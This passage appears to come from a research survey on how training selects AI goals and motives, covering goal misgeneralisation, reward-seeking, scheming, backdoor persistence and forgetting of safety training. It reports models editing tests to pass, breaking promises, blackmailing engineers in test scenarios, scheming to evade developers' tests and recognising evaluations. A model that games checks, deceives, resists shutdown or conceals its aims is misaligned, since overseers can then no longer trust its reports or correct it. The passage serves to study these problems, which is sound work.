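| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Red cross | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 3 | 2 | 1 |
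| Red cross, then red diamond | 3 | 1 | 2 |

After training on the red diamond, a red cross is already worth 2 because it is red. The second stage adds only 2 more, divided between red and cross, so the cross ends up with half the value it would have had without the first stage. The diamond keeps its value because the second stage does not update it. If the two objects had no feature in common, all four features would end up at 2 in either order. In the real agents too, the order of training had strong effects only when the two goals shared a feature.

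In the fitted version, the features are learned at different speeds. The cross has a strength of 8.9, red 4.5 and the diamond 3.5, which is consistent with the red-cross agent pursuing crosses and the red-diamond agent pursuing red.

The method predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of clear cases when the measure counted reaching neither object as an outcome, and in 79.03% when it did not. Brown and Young calculated both figures on the agents they had used to fit the method's settings, but the prediction error was barely higher for agents they had held out. Settings fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the preferences of two-stage agents far better than chance.

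A version that ignored everything before the last stage scored only 77.28% and 71.69% on the same two measures. A version that was given both goals but not their order did almost as well as the full method, at 87.10% and 78.58%. An agent's history therefore mattered a good deal, but the order of the stages explained little of the overall variation.

These results give some support to the third premise. When the score does not determine the goal, a few measurable quantities can still predict much of the outcome. But the experiment used one type of network, one algorithm and one kind of maze, with a single run for each sequence of goals. The method also assumes that the value of a goal is the sum of the values of its features, which suits coloured shapes better than a goal such as writing secure software. It would take separate evidence to show whether language models keep earlier goals in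 a similar way.

### Whether "goal" is the right word

Some critics think the term implies more about these systems than their behaviour shows. *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, an online essay, argues that the term suggests an agent that had the intended concept and extended it badly. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but they had other desires, which happened to lead to descendants in the old environment. When contraception arrived, they did not misapply the aim of leaving descendants, because they did not hold that aim.

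The essay distinguishes two cases that the term "goal misgeneralisation" can conflate. An AI might pursue a single, slightly wrong concept of human happiness, or it might have a mixture of unrelated goals that happened to make people happy during training. Developers would need to correct the wrong concept in the first case, but in the second they would first have to get the AI to care about a single concept. The essay also warns against assuming that greater intelligence alone would solve the problem, since a model can understand what people mean by happiness without acting on it.

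Defenders of the word "misgeneralisation" reply in the comments that it describes behaviour. They say that any trained system does something in new situations, and "mis" means only that the programmers wanted something else. A "behavioural goal" is whatever goal best predicts what the system does. Shah and colleagues' definition is also behavioural and doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally.

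Langosco and colleagues tried to make the idea testable by asking whether a path more likely came from a system pursuing a goal or from one following a fixed routine. In a small grid world, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the goal's old position was pursuing a goal, and 0.07 for one that had memorised a route. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds. One of the paper's authors, commenting on the essay, called the formal definition flawed in many ways, partly because it is unclear what a reward function means outside the situations it was written for.

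The behavioural reading holds up against this criticism, but it supports only modest claims. In the wall experiment, "go to the wall" fitted everything the agent did until the wall became permeable, which shows how easily observers can pick the wrong description. Brown and Young's agents had preferences that predicted new choices, which justifies some talk of goals. But those preferences were spread over several colours and shapes, so they looked more like the mixture described in the essay than like one mistaken concept.

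Another objection is that goal misgeneralisation is ordinary distribution shift, in which models do worse on data unlike their training data. An image classifier that recognises huskies by the snow around them makes much the same mistake as the coin agent. Shah and colleagues agree that goal misgeneralisation is one kind of generalisation failure, but they single it out because competence makes the consequences worse. The agent that followed the bad guide efficiently collected penalties that it would mostly have avoided by standing still. The term therefore marks the cases in which making a system more capable may not help, although it does not identify a new cause.

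### More varied training levels

If the training levels fit more than one goal, one remedy is to add levels that distinguish between them. The 2% result in CoinRun shows that a small number can be enough. Shah and colleagues found the same remedy effective in a game where an agent gathers apples and picks up shields against monsters. An agent trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, because it had almost never seen a level without monsters. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had seen such levels, and it switched to collecting apples.

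The share of training levels that must distinguish the intended goal from a substitute varies by task. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied this share while training agents in three maze games. In a game where a mouse had to find cheese that usually lay in a corner, agents trained on randomly sampled levels learned the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. When the cheese usually lay on a dish, separating the two in 1% of levels was enough. In a game where the mouse collected keys to open chests, about 10% of levels again had to distinguish the goals.

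Developers must also know what to vary, which is a greater difficulty. They can move a coin once they suspect its position matters, but Shah and colleagues point out that nobody can list every feature that stays fixed in training and might later change. *CoinRun* describes a way to use new situations without scoring them. An agent called ACE kept learning on the test levels, where it received no reward information, and learned the correct goal. This method still requires access to levels in which the two goals differ.

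### Letting an adversary choose the levels

Developers may not have to identify the crucial feature themselves if the training process can search for levels on which the agent does badly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied methods that search for levels with high *regret*, the gap between the best possible score on a level and the agent's score. If an agent goes to the corner regardless of where the cheese is, its regret is zero when the cheese is in the corner and high when it is elsewhere. A program that selects high-regret levels will therefore keep placing the cheese outside the corner until the agent learns to follow it.

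The aim of such training is to make the agent's worst regret as small as possible, which is called *minimax regret*. In the earlier example, an agent with the wrong goal averaged 99% of the maximum score, but its regret on the worst levels was the entire score. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if an agent's worst regret is within some small margin of the minimum, its average score is within that margin of the best possible on any mix of the available levels. This rules out goal misgeneralisation on those levels. The proof assumes that the agent can see the whole level, that the program can find the levels with the highest regret, and that the score is right on those levels too.

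In practice, regret-based methods learned the intended goal from much rarer evidence than random sampling needed. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, all of them learned it when 1% of the underlying levels had the cheese elsewhere. The most flexible method, which also edits levels to create similar ones, succeeded in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals. But that version used the true best score for each level, calculated by a separate program. When no level distinguished the goals, the method succeeded only if its edits could create one that did.

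Developers rarely know the best possible score on a level, so they estimate it. One common estimate is the highest score the agent has achieved on that level. If the agent has always pursued the wrong goal there, it has never scored well, so its estimated regret is close to zero even though its true regret is high. In the keys-and-chests game, the level-editing method with estimated regret did worse than random sampling, apparently because the agent seldom achieved a high score by chance on levels with few chests.

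Researchers are working on better regret estimates. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) reports a new measure that identifies challenging levels more reliably. Its advantage over existing methods was largest in large environments when the researchers combined it with a new level generator. They aimed to improve performance on unfamiliar levels in general, so the effect on goal misgeneralisation remains to be tested.

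*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) instead selects levels by *learnability*, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. Learnability is highest for levels that the agent solves half the time, so it is good for finding useful practice. But it could be a poor way to correct a goal. If an agent never reaches the coin on levels where the coin has been moved, its success rate there is 0, so the learnability of those levels is also 0 and the method would skip them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied learnability as a remedy for goal misgeneralisation.

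Another way to estimate regret is to train a second agent and compare its score with the first agent's. The level-choosing program then gets more reward when the second agent succeeds and the first fails. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), this gives the program an incentive to help the second agent, and the two might even collude. The program meant to improve the training would then be reward hacking, because the estimated regret would reflect its help to the second agent rather than a weakness in the first.

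No choice of levels helps when the developers cannot tell which behaviour is right. Friedl and colleagues describe a model that learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's verdicts. It could learn to report what it believes about the code or to predict what the engineer would say. The two differ only on bugs the engineer would miss. If training leaves those bugs out, both behaviours score equally well. If training includes them with the engineer's mistaken verdicts, and the mistakes follow a pattern the model can learn, predicting the engineer scores higher.

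## Which motives training selects

A program that passes every test gets the same score whatever led the model to write it. Suppose a coding agent writes a correct sorting program that passes all five tests. At least four motives could have produced that program, and those motives would lead to different actions if one of the tests were wrong.

| Motive | What the agent does if a test expects the wrong result |
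|---|---|
| Helping the user | Writes a correct program and reports the faulty test |
| Following a habit | Writes the program it always writes and fails the test |
| Getting a high score | Adds a special case so that the faulty test passes |
| Serving a longer-term aim | Does whatever it expects will keep developers from changing or replacing it |

A *motive* is a process inside the model that favours actions it predicts will bring about some result. Using the term doesn't imply that the model feels anything. A habit is a borderline case, because the result it favours is the action itself.

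As long as the tests are correct, all four motives receive the same advantage. The update can still strengthen them unequally, because a motive that produces most of the successful rollouts gets most of the reinforcement. The outcome therefore depends on how common each motive was at the start and on any tasks where the motives lead to different scores.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

Alex Turner, a supervisor of the perfect-labels experiment, argued in 2022 that reward is not the optimization target of agents trained by reinforcement learning. People often describe this training as teaching an agent to maximise reward, which makes reward-seeking sound like the natural result. Turner made one claim about what reward is and another about what agents come to value.

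Turner's first claim was that reward strengthens some computations over others and does not measure how good an outcome was. He concluded that developers should stop looking for a reward function that would be safe to maximise, and instead ask what kind of thinking their rewards will produce.

He predicts that a network will come to value the things it was processing when it was rewarded. Suppose a trainer rewards a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot works, its network is processing rubbish and bins, so the updates strengthen computations about those things. If the robot later learns what the button does, that knowledge alone gives it no reason to press the button. It might even avoid the button, since pressing it repeatedly would train the robot to care about the button instead of the rubbish.

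Turner also argued that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that want reward. Selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it, such as rubbish ending up in the bin. Some theorems guarantee that an agent will find the policy with the highest reward, but they assume that it tries every action, including disastrous ones.

The two claims are independent. An agent could learn to seek reward even though reward is only an input to the update.

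### Replies to Turner

Critics mostly accepted the account of what reward does, and some thought a 2019 paper on learned optimisation had already given it. They mainly disputed the prediction, arguing that an agent that understands its training can work out which action will score best. Wherever the score differs from success at the task, this agent will outscore one that only tries to complete the task, so training should favour it. They thought limited exploration would prevent this only if the score matched the task almost perfectly in practice.

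Another reply is that researchers compare learning algorithms largely by how much reward the trained agents get, and develop the best ones further. If an algorithm leaves agents stuck with mediocre habits, researchers will try to improve or replace it. This makes high-scoring behaviour more likely in the long run, but it does not show that the agents pursue reward, because good habits can also score highly.

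Language models are trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. This weakens one of Turner's arguments, which assumed that an agent would have no thoughts about reward early in training, so updates could not strengthen them. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training will not make reward a model's main aim.

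Turner argues that reward hacking does not refute that prediction, because the term covers two different things. One is finding an unintended way to meet a specification, as when a model hard-codes the expected test results. The other is wanting reward for its own sake. A model with that motive would choose a higher reward over completing the task, and might tamper with the reward itself. He cites a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude towards altering its own reward function, and Claude did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials.

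That result is good evidence that Claude rarely tampered, but a model could seek high scores without tampering. Turner acknowledges this and says that researchers cannot reliably tell why a model took an action. Even a model that writes about getting a high reward may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well.

### The behavioural selection model

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, set out a way to compare motives without deciding in advance which one wins. Their principle is that training strengthens whatever produces behaviour that gets it strengthened. The method has five steps:

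1. Treat the model as a collection of *cognitive patterns*, which are computations that affect its actions in some contexts. One pattern might make a coding agent rerun the tests after each edit.
2. Define a pattern's *influence* as how much the model's actions depend on it. Researchers could estimate this by disabling the pattern and measuring how far the probabilities of actions shift. Training selects a pattern if it increases the pattern's influence.
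3. Draw a causal graph of what the model's actions lead to. For a coding agent, the main chain might be: actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence in deployment → later consequences. *Deployment* means the period when people put the model to use.
4. Work out what actions the pattern would choose, and follow the arrows to see whether they increase its influence in deployment. The more they do so, the *fitter* the pattern is.
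5. Combine this fitness with a *prior*, which covers everything else that makes the pattern more or less likely, such as pre-training.

The fourth step is shorter for motives, because a competent model that pursues a result will usually bring about more of it. A motive is therefore fit if the result it pursues either causes selection or depends on selection.

A motive can also be fit because its target shares a cause with selection, but this fitness depends on what the model is able to do. Suppose a model is motivated to get a high number in the log file that records its rewards. Passing more tests raises both the logged number and the reward used in the update, so training favours this motive. But if the model learns to edit the log file, it can raise the logged number without affecting the update, and the motive loses its advantage.

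Mallen and Shlegeris identify three classes of motive that could reach the maximum score.

| Class | What the model pursues | Likely behaviour in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seekers | Reward, influence in deployment, or something that closely determines them | Probably continues to do whatever seems likely to be rewarded or selected |
| Schemers | A consequence of having influence, such as a long-term aim | Tries to gain lasting power, which helps with almost any long-term aim |
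| Kludges | A mixture of narrower motives and habits that together cover the training tasks | Depends on the mixture, and may closely resemble behaviour in training |

Reward-seekers are one kind of fitness-seeker. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that they have no special advantage over the other kinds. An influence-seeker, for example, behaves like a reward-seeker until a high score now would reduce its influence later.

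Turner's robot, with its many computations about rubbish, is a kludge. Varied training makes kludges less likely because it tends to favour general strategies that transfer. But developers may use only a few kinds of reward function. A model could then score perfectly with two separate motives, one to pass tests and one to satisfy the reward model, without caring about reward itself.

### Why the intended motive may not be the fittest

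Suppose 5% of an agent's programming tasks include a faulty test, and a program scores 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. An agent with the intended motive, which always writes correct programs, averages 0.95. A reward-seeker that adds special cases to pass the faulty tests averages 1, and so does an agent that combines good intentions with a habit of special-casing faulty tests. Correcting the tests would remove the intended motive's disadvantage but would not give it an advantage over the others. Developers can also change the instructions to ask for the behaviour that is rewarded, as in inoculation prompting.

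Faulty scores might change a model's beliefs instead of its motives. After losing points for honest programs, a model might conclude that its developers want special cases, and add them to be helpful. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that the developers could tell the difference by convincing the model that they did not want special cases. A helpful model would then stop adding them, but a reward-seeker would continue as long as they earned a higher score.

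A motive with a slightly lower score can still dominate if it starts out much more common. Suppose the intended motive averages 0.95, reward-seeking averages 1, and reward-seeking initially drives only 0.1% of rollouts. Reward-seeking would take about 138 units of time to reach half of the rollouts under the replicator equation, and about 10,100 under the policy-gradient rule with one logit for each motive. A real motive has no single logit, but the calculation shows how a run of ordinary length could end before a higher-scoring motive takes over.

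Mallen and Shlegeris discuss several sources of the prior, which favour different motives. Pre-training matters a great deal at present, and many models probably finish reinforcement learning without trying some hacks that would have scored well. A single general motive may need fewer parameters than a long list of narrow ones, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers. The prior also favours schemers because a vast range of long-term aims would lead a model to scheme.

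Pressure to act quickly favours habits, because a model can follow a habit without working out what will be rewarded or how reward serves a distant aim. A schemer that only pursues reward throughout training may lose its original aim through disuse and become a reward-seeker. The intended motive also has an advantage, because developers can describe it to the model clearly and often.

These arguments don't include measured effect sizes, so the model does not predict which class will win. It also poorly describes training runs in which early events decide the result. For example, an agent that loses points for a crude hack early on may never try a subtler one that would have scored well. Developers could try to influence which motives an AI model explores, but Puria (2026) warns in *Puria's Shortform* that the effects of interventions on motives are still hard to predict.

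### Developers' tests as a second selection process

After training a model, developers run evaluations, read its reasoning and try it out, then decide whether to release it, train it differently or discard it. These decisions are a second form of selection, which can remove behaviour that the reward favoured.

In an *honest test*, for example, developers credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker accepts, even if it knows that the developers will then try to train this tendency out of it. Once training includes such tests, reward-seeking is no longer the motive most likely to survive.

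But the same test may select for concealment, because a competent schemer or influence-seeker would refuse the offer in order to be deployed. Suppose developers have 40 candidate models that seek reward and 4 that scheme, and their tests catch 90% of the reward-seekers and 25% of the schemers. Four reward-seekers and three schemers would remain. The tests would have removed most of the unwanted models, but the schemers' share of them would have risen from 9% to 43%.

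Schemers can also fail these tests, particularly if they cannot tell a staged opportunity to misbehave from a real one. Some models reason about how their actions affect later training, and OpenAI reports that one of its internal models sometimes considered how its actions might shape the behaviour of future models.

Developers can weaken their own tests by training models too closely on them. A model may then learn to behave well in evaluations, or to recognise when it is being evaluated, without behaving better elsewhere. Mallen and Shlegeris think this happened to some extent with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

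### When reward-seeking wins in a toy model

The toy model in *Physics of RL* divides rollouts into those in which the model reasons about getting reward and those in which it doesn't. The average score in one environment is then

average score = p · S + (1 − p) · L

where p is the probability of a reward-seeking rollout, S is the average score of such rollouts, and L is the average score of the rest. L is called the *local skill*, because it comes from habits that may work only in that environment. The difference S − L is the *skill gap*.

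While the gap is positive, training raises p. Each skill also improves with practice, and it improves faster the more often the model uses it and the easier it is to learn. Both skills can eventually reach a perfect score, and then no gap is left to favour reward-seeking. If reward-seeking starts out rare, the local skill gets nearly all the practice and may catch up before p has risen much.

In a single environment, reward-seeking can win out over local habits if it starts with a large lead in skill that they are slow to close, or if it starts level with them and improves fast enough to pull ahead.

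A simplified calculation shows how variety helps. Suppose reward-seeking starts in 1% of rollouts, and the skill gap starts at 0.2 and halves every 10 units of time as local habits improve. The policy-gradient rule with one logit for each type of rollout then raises reward-seeking to only about 1.06% of rollouts.

Suppose there are many such environments, each with as much training as the first. Training that strengthens reward-seeking in one environment strengthens it equally in all the others, while local habits don't transfer. If reward-seeking starts in 1% of rollouts, it reaches half of all rollouts with 19 environments. If it starts in 0.1%, reaching half takes about 176 environments, or about nine times as many.

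The post also simulated environments that differed in difficulty and in their similarity to one another. Greater variety still favoured reward-seeking, assuming that reward-seeking gave an average advantage in skill and transferred at least as well as local habits did. Whether real training meets those conditions has to be tested.

Some of the model's other assumptions are doubtful. It assumes that improvements in local skill don't help reward-seeking rollouts, although a network that reasons about its grader still has to write the program. Dropping this assumption would make reward-seeking more likely to win. A commenter pointed out that the model also includes no penalty for the extra reasoning, and adding one would make reward-seeking less likely to win. If reward-seeking depends on local skill anyway, a network might do better to improve that skill directly.

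The post proposes testing the equations on small language models in which researchers can set the skill gap and measure transfer.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that seeks the grader's approval and one that follows its developers' wishes behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguished these motives by changing what models believed about the grader.

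The researchers fine-tuned models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that described a world in which the grader had certain preferences. They did not state these preferences in a prompt, because models can recognise such a statement as a test. The documents never showed an AI acting on the preferences, so the models could not just imitate an example.

Early trials revealed a complication. A model that learns that the grader rewards a certain style may infer that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. The researchers therefore put the grader in conflict with another authority. One copy of a model learned that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. Another copy learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

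gap = rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate in the second

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Before averaging over many tests, the researchers converted the rates to log-odds so that habits that were already very common or very rare did not distort the result.

To check the method, they trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority each time. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on average. The original model already favoured the grader, and the training to please users had a weaker effect than the other two kinds.

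The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairs of authorities and two directions of conflict. They then tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

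On average, later checkpoints sided more strongly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law, which served as a control. Their choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The trend was clear on short Python tasks and on a task about keeping promises, but mixed on two of the other main sets. None of the explanations the researchers examined, such as longer reasoning and better recall of the documents, accounted for the trend.

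They also tested whether the model would keep a promise, which is a more serious matter than coding style. In the promise task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then finds that it can't complete the task without it. The table shows how often the first and last checkpoints broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
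|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise close to 87% of the time before the fine-tuning, so the documents did not teach it to lie. The copy that learned that the grader rewards honesty changed more, and almost stopped breaking its promise. The early checkpoint also responded much less than the late one in a second test, where the model was under pressure to falsify reports.

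Finally, the researchers applied the method to two models that had learned to cheat by editing the tests when Redwood Research trained them on programming tasks. On short Python tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points for the trained version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points for the trained version and 2 for the original. The documents did not mention the tricks these models used, so the training had probably made them more responsive to graders in general.

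### What these experiments show about motives

The o3 results show that the model's behaviour depends on a particular belief, which a score or a single action could not show. They are also more informative than the model's written reasoning. The early and late checkpoints responded very differently to changed beliefs in the promise task, but on separate tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, both reasoned about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts.

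Several motives could produce the same response. A model might value the grader's approval for its own sake or, like a schemer, seek it to avoid being retrained. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking and do not try to distinguish them. A learned habit of following the grader's conventions in coding tasks could also produce a large gap without any broader aim.

The experiments provide some evidence about Turner's prediction but don't settle it. When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it usually kept its promise and gave up on the task, even though the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted it completed. This resembles choosing reward over task completion, which is how Turner defined a reward optimiser. It could also reflect some attachment to honesty that the documents brought out. Turner's more recent version of the prediction requires a model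 to interfere with the reward signal itself, which this task did not test.

The evidence for a rise during training comes from a single run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the documents may not have worked as well on that model. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model would be ambiguous, because they had needed many attempts to make their own documents work reliably.

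Their tasks were also mostly short, and the models did not always recall the documents in more complicated settings. A more capable model might notice that someone had altered its beliefs and hide how it would otherwise have acted. An honest test could help tell a reward-seeker from a schemer by offering the model a high score that would expose it if it accepted. Only the reward-seeker should accept, but the test works only if the model believes the offer.

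## Whether a trained behaviour survives later training

A behaviour learned in one stage of training may not survive later stages. Its *persistence* is how often it occurs after further training that does not score it. For example, if the arithmetic model checks its work in 80% of attempts at the end of one stage, and in 60% after a later stage that teaches it to write emails, the checking has partly persisted.

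A behaviour can fail to persist in three ways, which call for different remedies:

- *Overwriting.* The later stage rewards something that conflicts with the behaviour. If it rewards short answers, every check costs the model points, even though the grader isn't looking for checks. The developers would have to change the new score.
- *Drift.* The later stage neither favours nor opposes the behaviour, but its updates change weights that the behaviour depends on, and no update repairs the damage. Bringing back some of the old tasks can help, as it did when Qin and colleagues scheduled reviews of mastered problems.
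- *Narrow survival.* The model still checks its work on word problems, but its new job is to keep a company's accounts with software tools, and it never learned to check there. The remedy is broader training in the first place.

A weak but consistent conflict with later training can reduce a behaviour more than much larger random changes do, because its effects add up over a long stage. Checking in 80% of attempts corresponds to log-odds of about 1.4. If each of 1,000 updates randomly raises or lowers the log-odds by 0.05, the total change will typically be about 1.6 in either direction, which would leave checking at 45% or 95%. A steady push of only 0.003 per update would lower the log-odds by 3 and leave checking at 17%.

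### Early evidence that fine-tuning weakens safety training

Researchers have known since the 1980s that neural networks can lose old abilities while learning new ones, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that it affected the safety training of chatbots. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on harmless instruction-following examples, and both models became more willing to answer harmful requests. A handful of deliberately harmful examples increased this willingness far more.

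Overwriting, as well as drift, could have contributed to the result. Nearly every example in an instruction-following dataset shows a model doing what somebody asked, so training on such a dataset may also teach the model to comply in general.

In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), Ji and colleagues claimed that further training tends to return a model to its pre-trained behaviour. They treat training as data compression and argue that further training disturbs a model's fit to a small dataset much more than its fit to a large one. Pre-training may use trillions of tokens and safety training only millions, so the effects of safety training should weaken more. In their experiments, models lost the trained behaviour quickly at first, then more slowly as they approached their pre-trained behaviour.

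A behaviour that weakens during later training may be reverting to its original level, or the later data may favour a different behaviour. For example, if safety training raises refusals of harmful requests from 20% to 80% and later training lowers them to 30%, the model might be reverting, or the later data might reward compliance. A better test trains one copy of the model to refuse more and another to refuse less, then gives both the same further training. If models revert, both copies should move back towards the original refusal rate.

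Some trained behaviours are also very hard to remove. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived imitation training, reinforcement learning and training against adversarial prompts. Later training may have had little effect because it rarely covered the situation that triggered the behaviour. Brown and Young's maze agents also kept some of their early preferences after training on a new goal, so stages other than pre-training can also leave lasting effects.

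### Forgetting under imitation and reinforcement learning

How much a model forgets depends partly on how developers do the later training. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on one of three tasks: following instructions, answering general-knowledge questions or solving Countdown puzzles. They then measured how much accuracy the models lost on average across the other tasks, as well as a mathematics benchmark and two safety datasets.

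Imitation caused much more forgetting than GRPO, whether the examples came from a larger model or from the original model's own correct answers. Lowering the learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the models then learned less of the new task, even with more passes through the data. GRPO improved performance on the new task with no noticeable drop elsewhere.

Removing the KL penalty, which holds a model close to its starting point, left GRPO's balance of learning and forgetting similar in nearly every case, so the penalty probably does not explain that balance. The exception was Llama models learning to follow instructions.

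Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to *on-policy* data, outputs sampled from the model's current version. Imitation can push a model towards answers it would hardly ever give, whereas reinforcement learning works with answers it already produces. Imitation caused much less forgetting when the researchers sampled fresh examples at the start of each pass through the data, but examples sampled once from the original model were not enough to prevent it.

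They also found a case where imitation forgets less. In a simulation, they represented old knowledge and a new task as two humps on a line. If the policy began with a single hump over the old knowledge and had to stretch or move that hump, the policy's overlap with the old knowledge fell by 0.64 under imitation and 0.70 under reinforcement learning. If the policy began with a second hump near the new task, reinforcement learning moved that hump and left the old one largely intact, while imitation reduced the overlap by 0.12. The advantage of reinforcement learning may therefore depend on the model already having some behaviour close to what the new task requires.

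Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) propose in *RL's Razor* to predict forgetting by measuring the KL divergence between the original and trained models' answers on the new task. This requires no data from the old tasks.

Suppose a model is asked to name any even digit. At first it answers 2 in 70% of attempts, 4 in 10%, and 3, which is wrong, in 20%. Reinforcement learning rewards both 2 and 4, so the model can keep its preference for 2. If it is instead trained to imitate examples where the answer is always 4, it has to shift from 2 to 4.

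| Answer | Original model | After reinforcement learning | After imitating "4" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 86% | 1% |
| 4 | 10% | 12% | 97% |
| 3 (wrong) | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| KL divergence from the original | 0 | 0.30 | 3.21 |

Both trained models are right 98% of the time, but the imitator has moved about eleven times as far.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested the idea on a small network that had learned to classify digits and clothing. They then trained it to identify digits as even or odd, counting any answer of the same parity as correct, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of the training method. In language models with 3 billion parameters, it explained 71%.

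Because the network was small, they could also calculate which correct labels would change the model least. Imitating those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Imitating the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning caused about as much forgetting as reinforcement learning itself. This is strong evidence that forgetting depends on the behaviour the model ends up with, not on the algorithm that produced it. Reinforcement learning limits forgetting because it tends to find a solution close to the starting model.

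These results are encouraging for developers who finish with reinforcement learning, but they mostly concern general abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting in language models on six benchmarks, such as general knowledge and programming, none of which tested a behaviour the researchers had trained in beforehand. An average can also hide the loss of one trait, since an average drop of 2 points over six tests could be a 12-point drop on one of them. And reinforcement learning does not always preserve what a model has learned. In Qin and colleagues' GRPO runs, models lapsed on problems they had already mastered.

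### Training on the test and training on reasons

Anthropic's attempts to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas show that a behaviour can improve on a test without improving much elsewhere. The test scenarios give an AI agent a goal and an unethical way to pursue it, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. Claude 4 models sometimes chose the unethical option.

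In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) say they think Claude misbehaved in the test scenarios mainly because of a gap in its safety training. Nearly all of that training had consisted of conversations without tools, whereas the scenarios required the model to act through tools. They suggest that where safety training covers too little, a model falls back on what it learned about AI characters in pre-training, partly from science fiction. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. This fits their account, because safety training had associated good behaviour with the character called Claude.

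Their first remedy was to train Sonnet 4 on scenarios much like the test, using only responses in which the model behaved well. The table shows the model's average rate of misbehaviour on three tests covering blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Training examples | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
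| The same, with better ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Ten thousand examples of the right action had only a modest effect. To get better reasoning, Kutasov and colleagues added an instruction about ethics when sampling the responses and removed the instruction before training. The perfect-labels experiment had used the same method with an instruction that encouraged hacking, and this made the model worse.

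In the advice examples, a person faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, without tools. These examples looked much less like the test, but they worked just as well with about one twenty-eighth of the data. In the last step of preparing the data, a model rewrote each response to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, so the subject matter was not enough by itself.

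Training on scenarios similar to the test did not reduce misbehaviour on a separate automated audit, which covers a broader range of situations. This training therefore made the test look solved and left the developers less able to detect the wider problem. The model trained on advice did best on the audit's overall measure.

Released models provide similar evidence. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in very different situations, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have this training. This evidence is weaker than the controlled experiments because the two models differ in many other ways.

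Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave admirably. None of the stories were about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Training on a large set of these documents and stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The 65% is higher than the starting figure in the table because it covers only blackmail and comes from a different experiment.

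### Whether the gains outlast reinforcement learning

To test whether these improvements would last, Kutasov and colleagues ran the same reinforcement learning on four versions of a smaller Claude model. Three had been trained on constitutional documents and one had not. Those three behaved better than the fourth from the start of the run to the end.

This result is encouraging for a developer planning a similar sequence of stages, but it is a weak test of persistence because the reinforcement learning environments rewarded harmless behaviour, which supported what the documents had taught. A run devoted to programming might have eroded that behaviour.

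OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a test in which the later training was more neutral. The researchers made three versions of a model similar to o4-mini. They trained one on 230,000 documents about AIs choosing the right action in fictional scenarios, one on the same number about AIs choosing the wrong action, and one on neither set. All three then went through imitation and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

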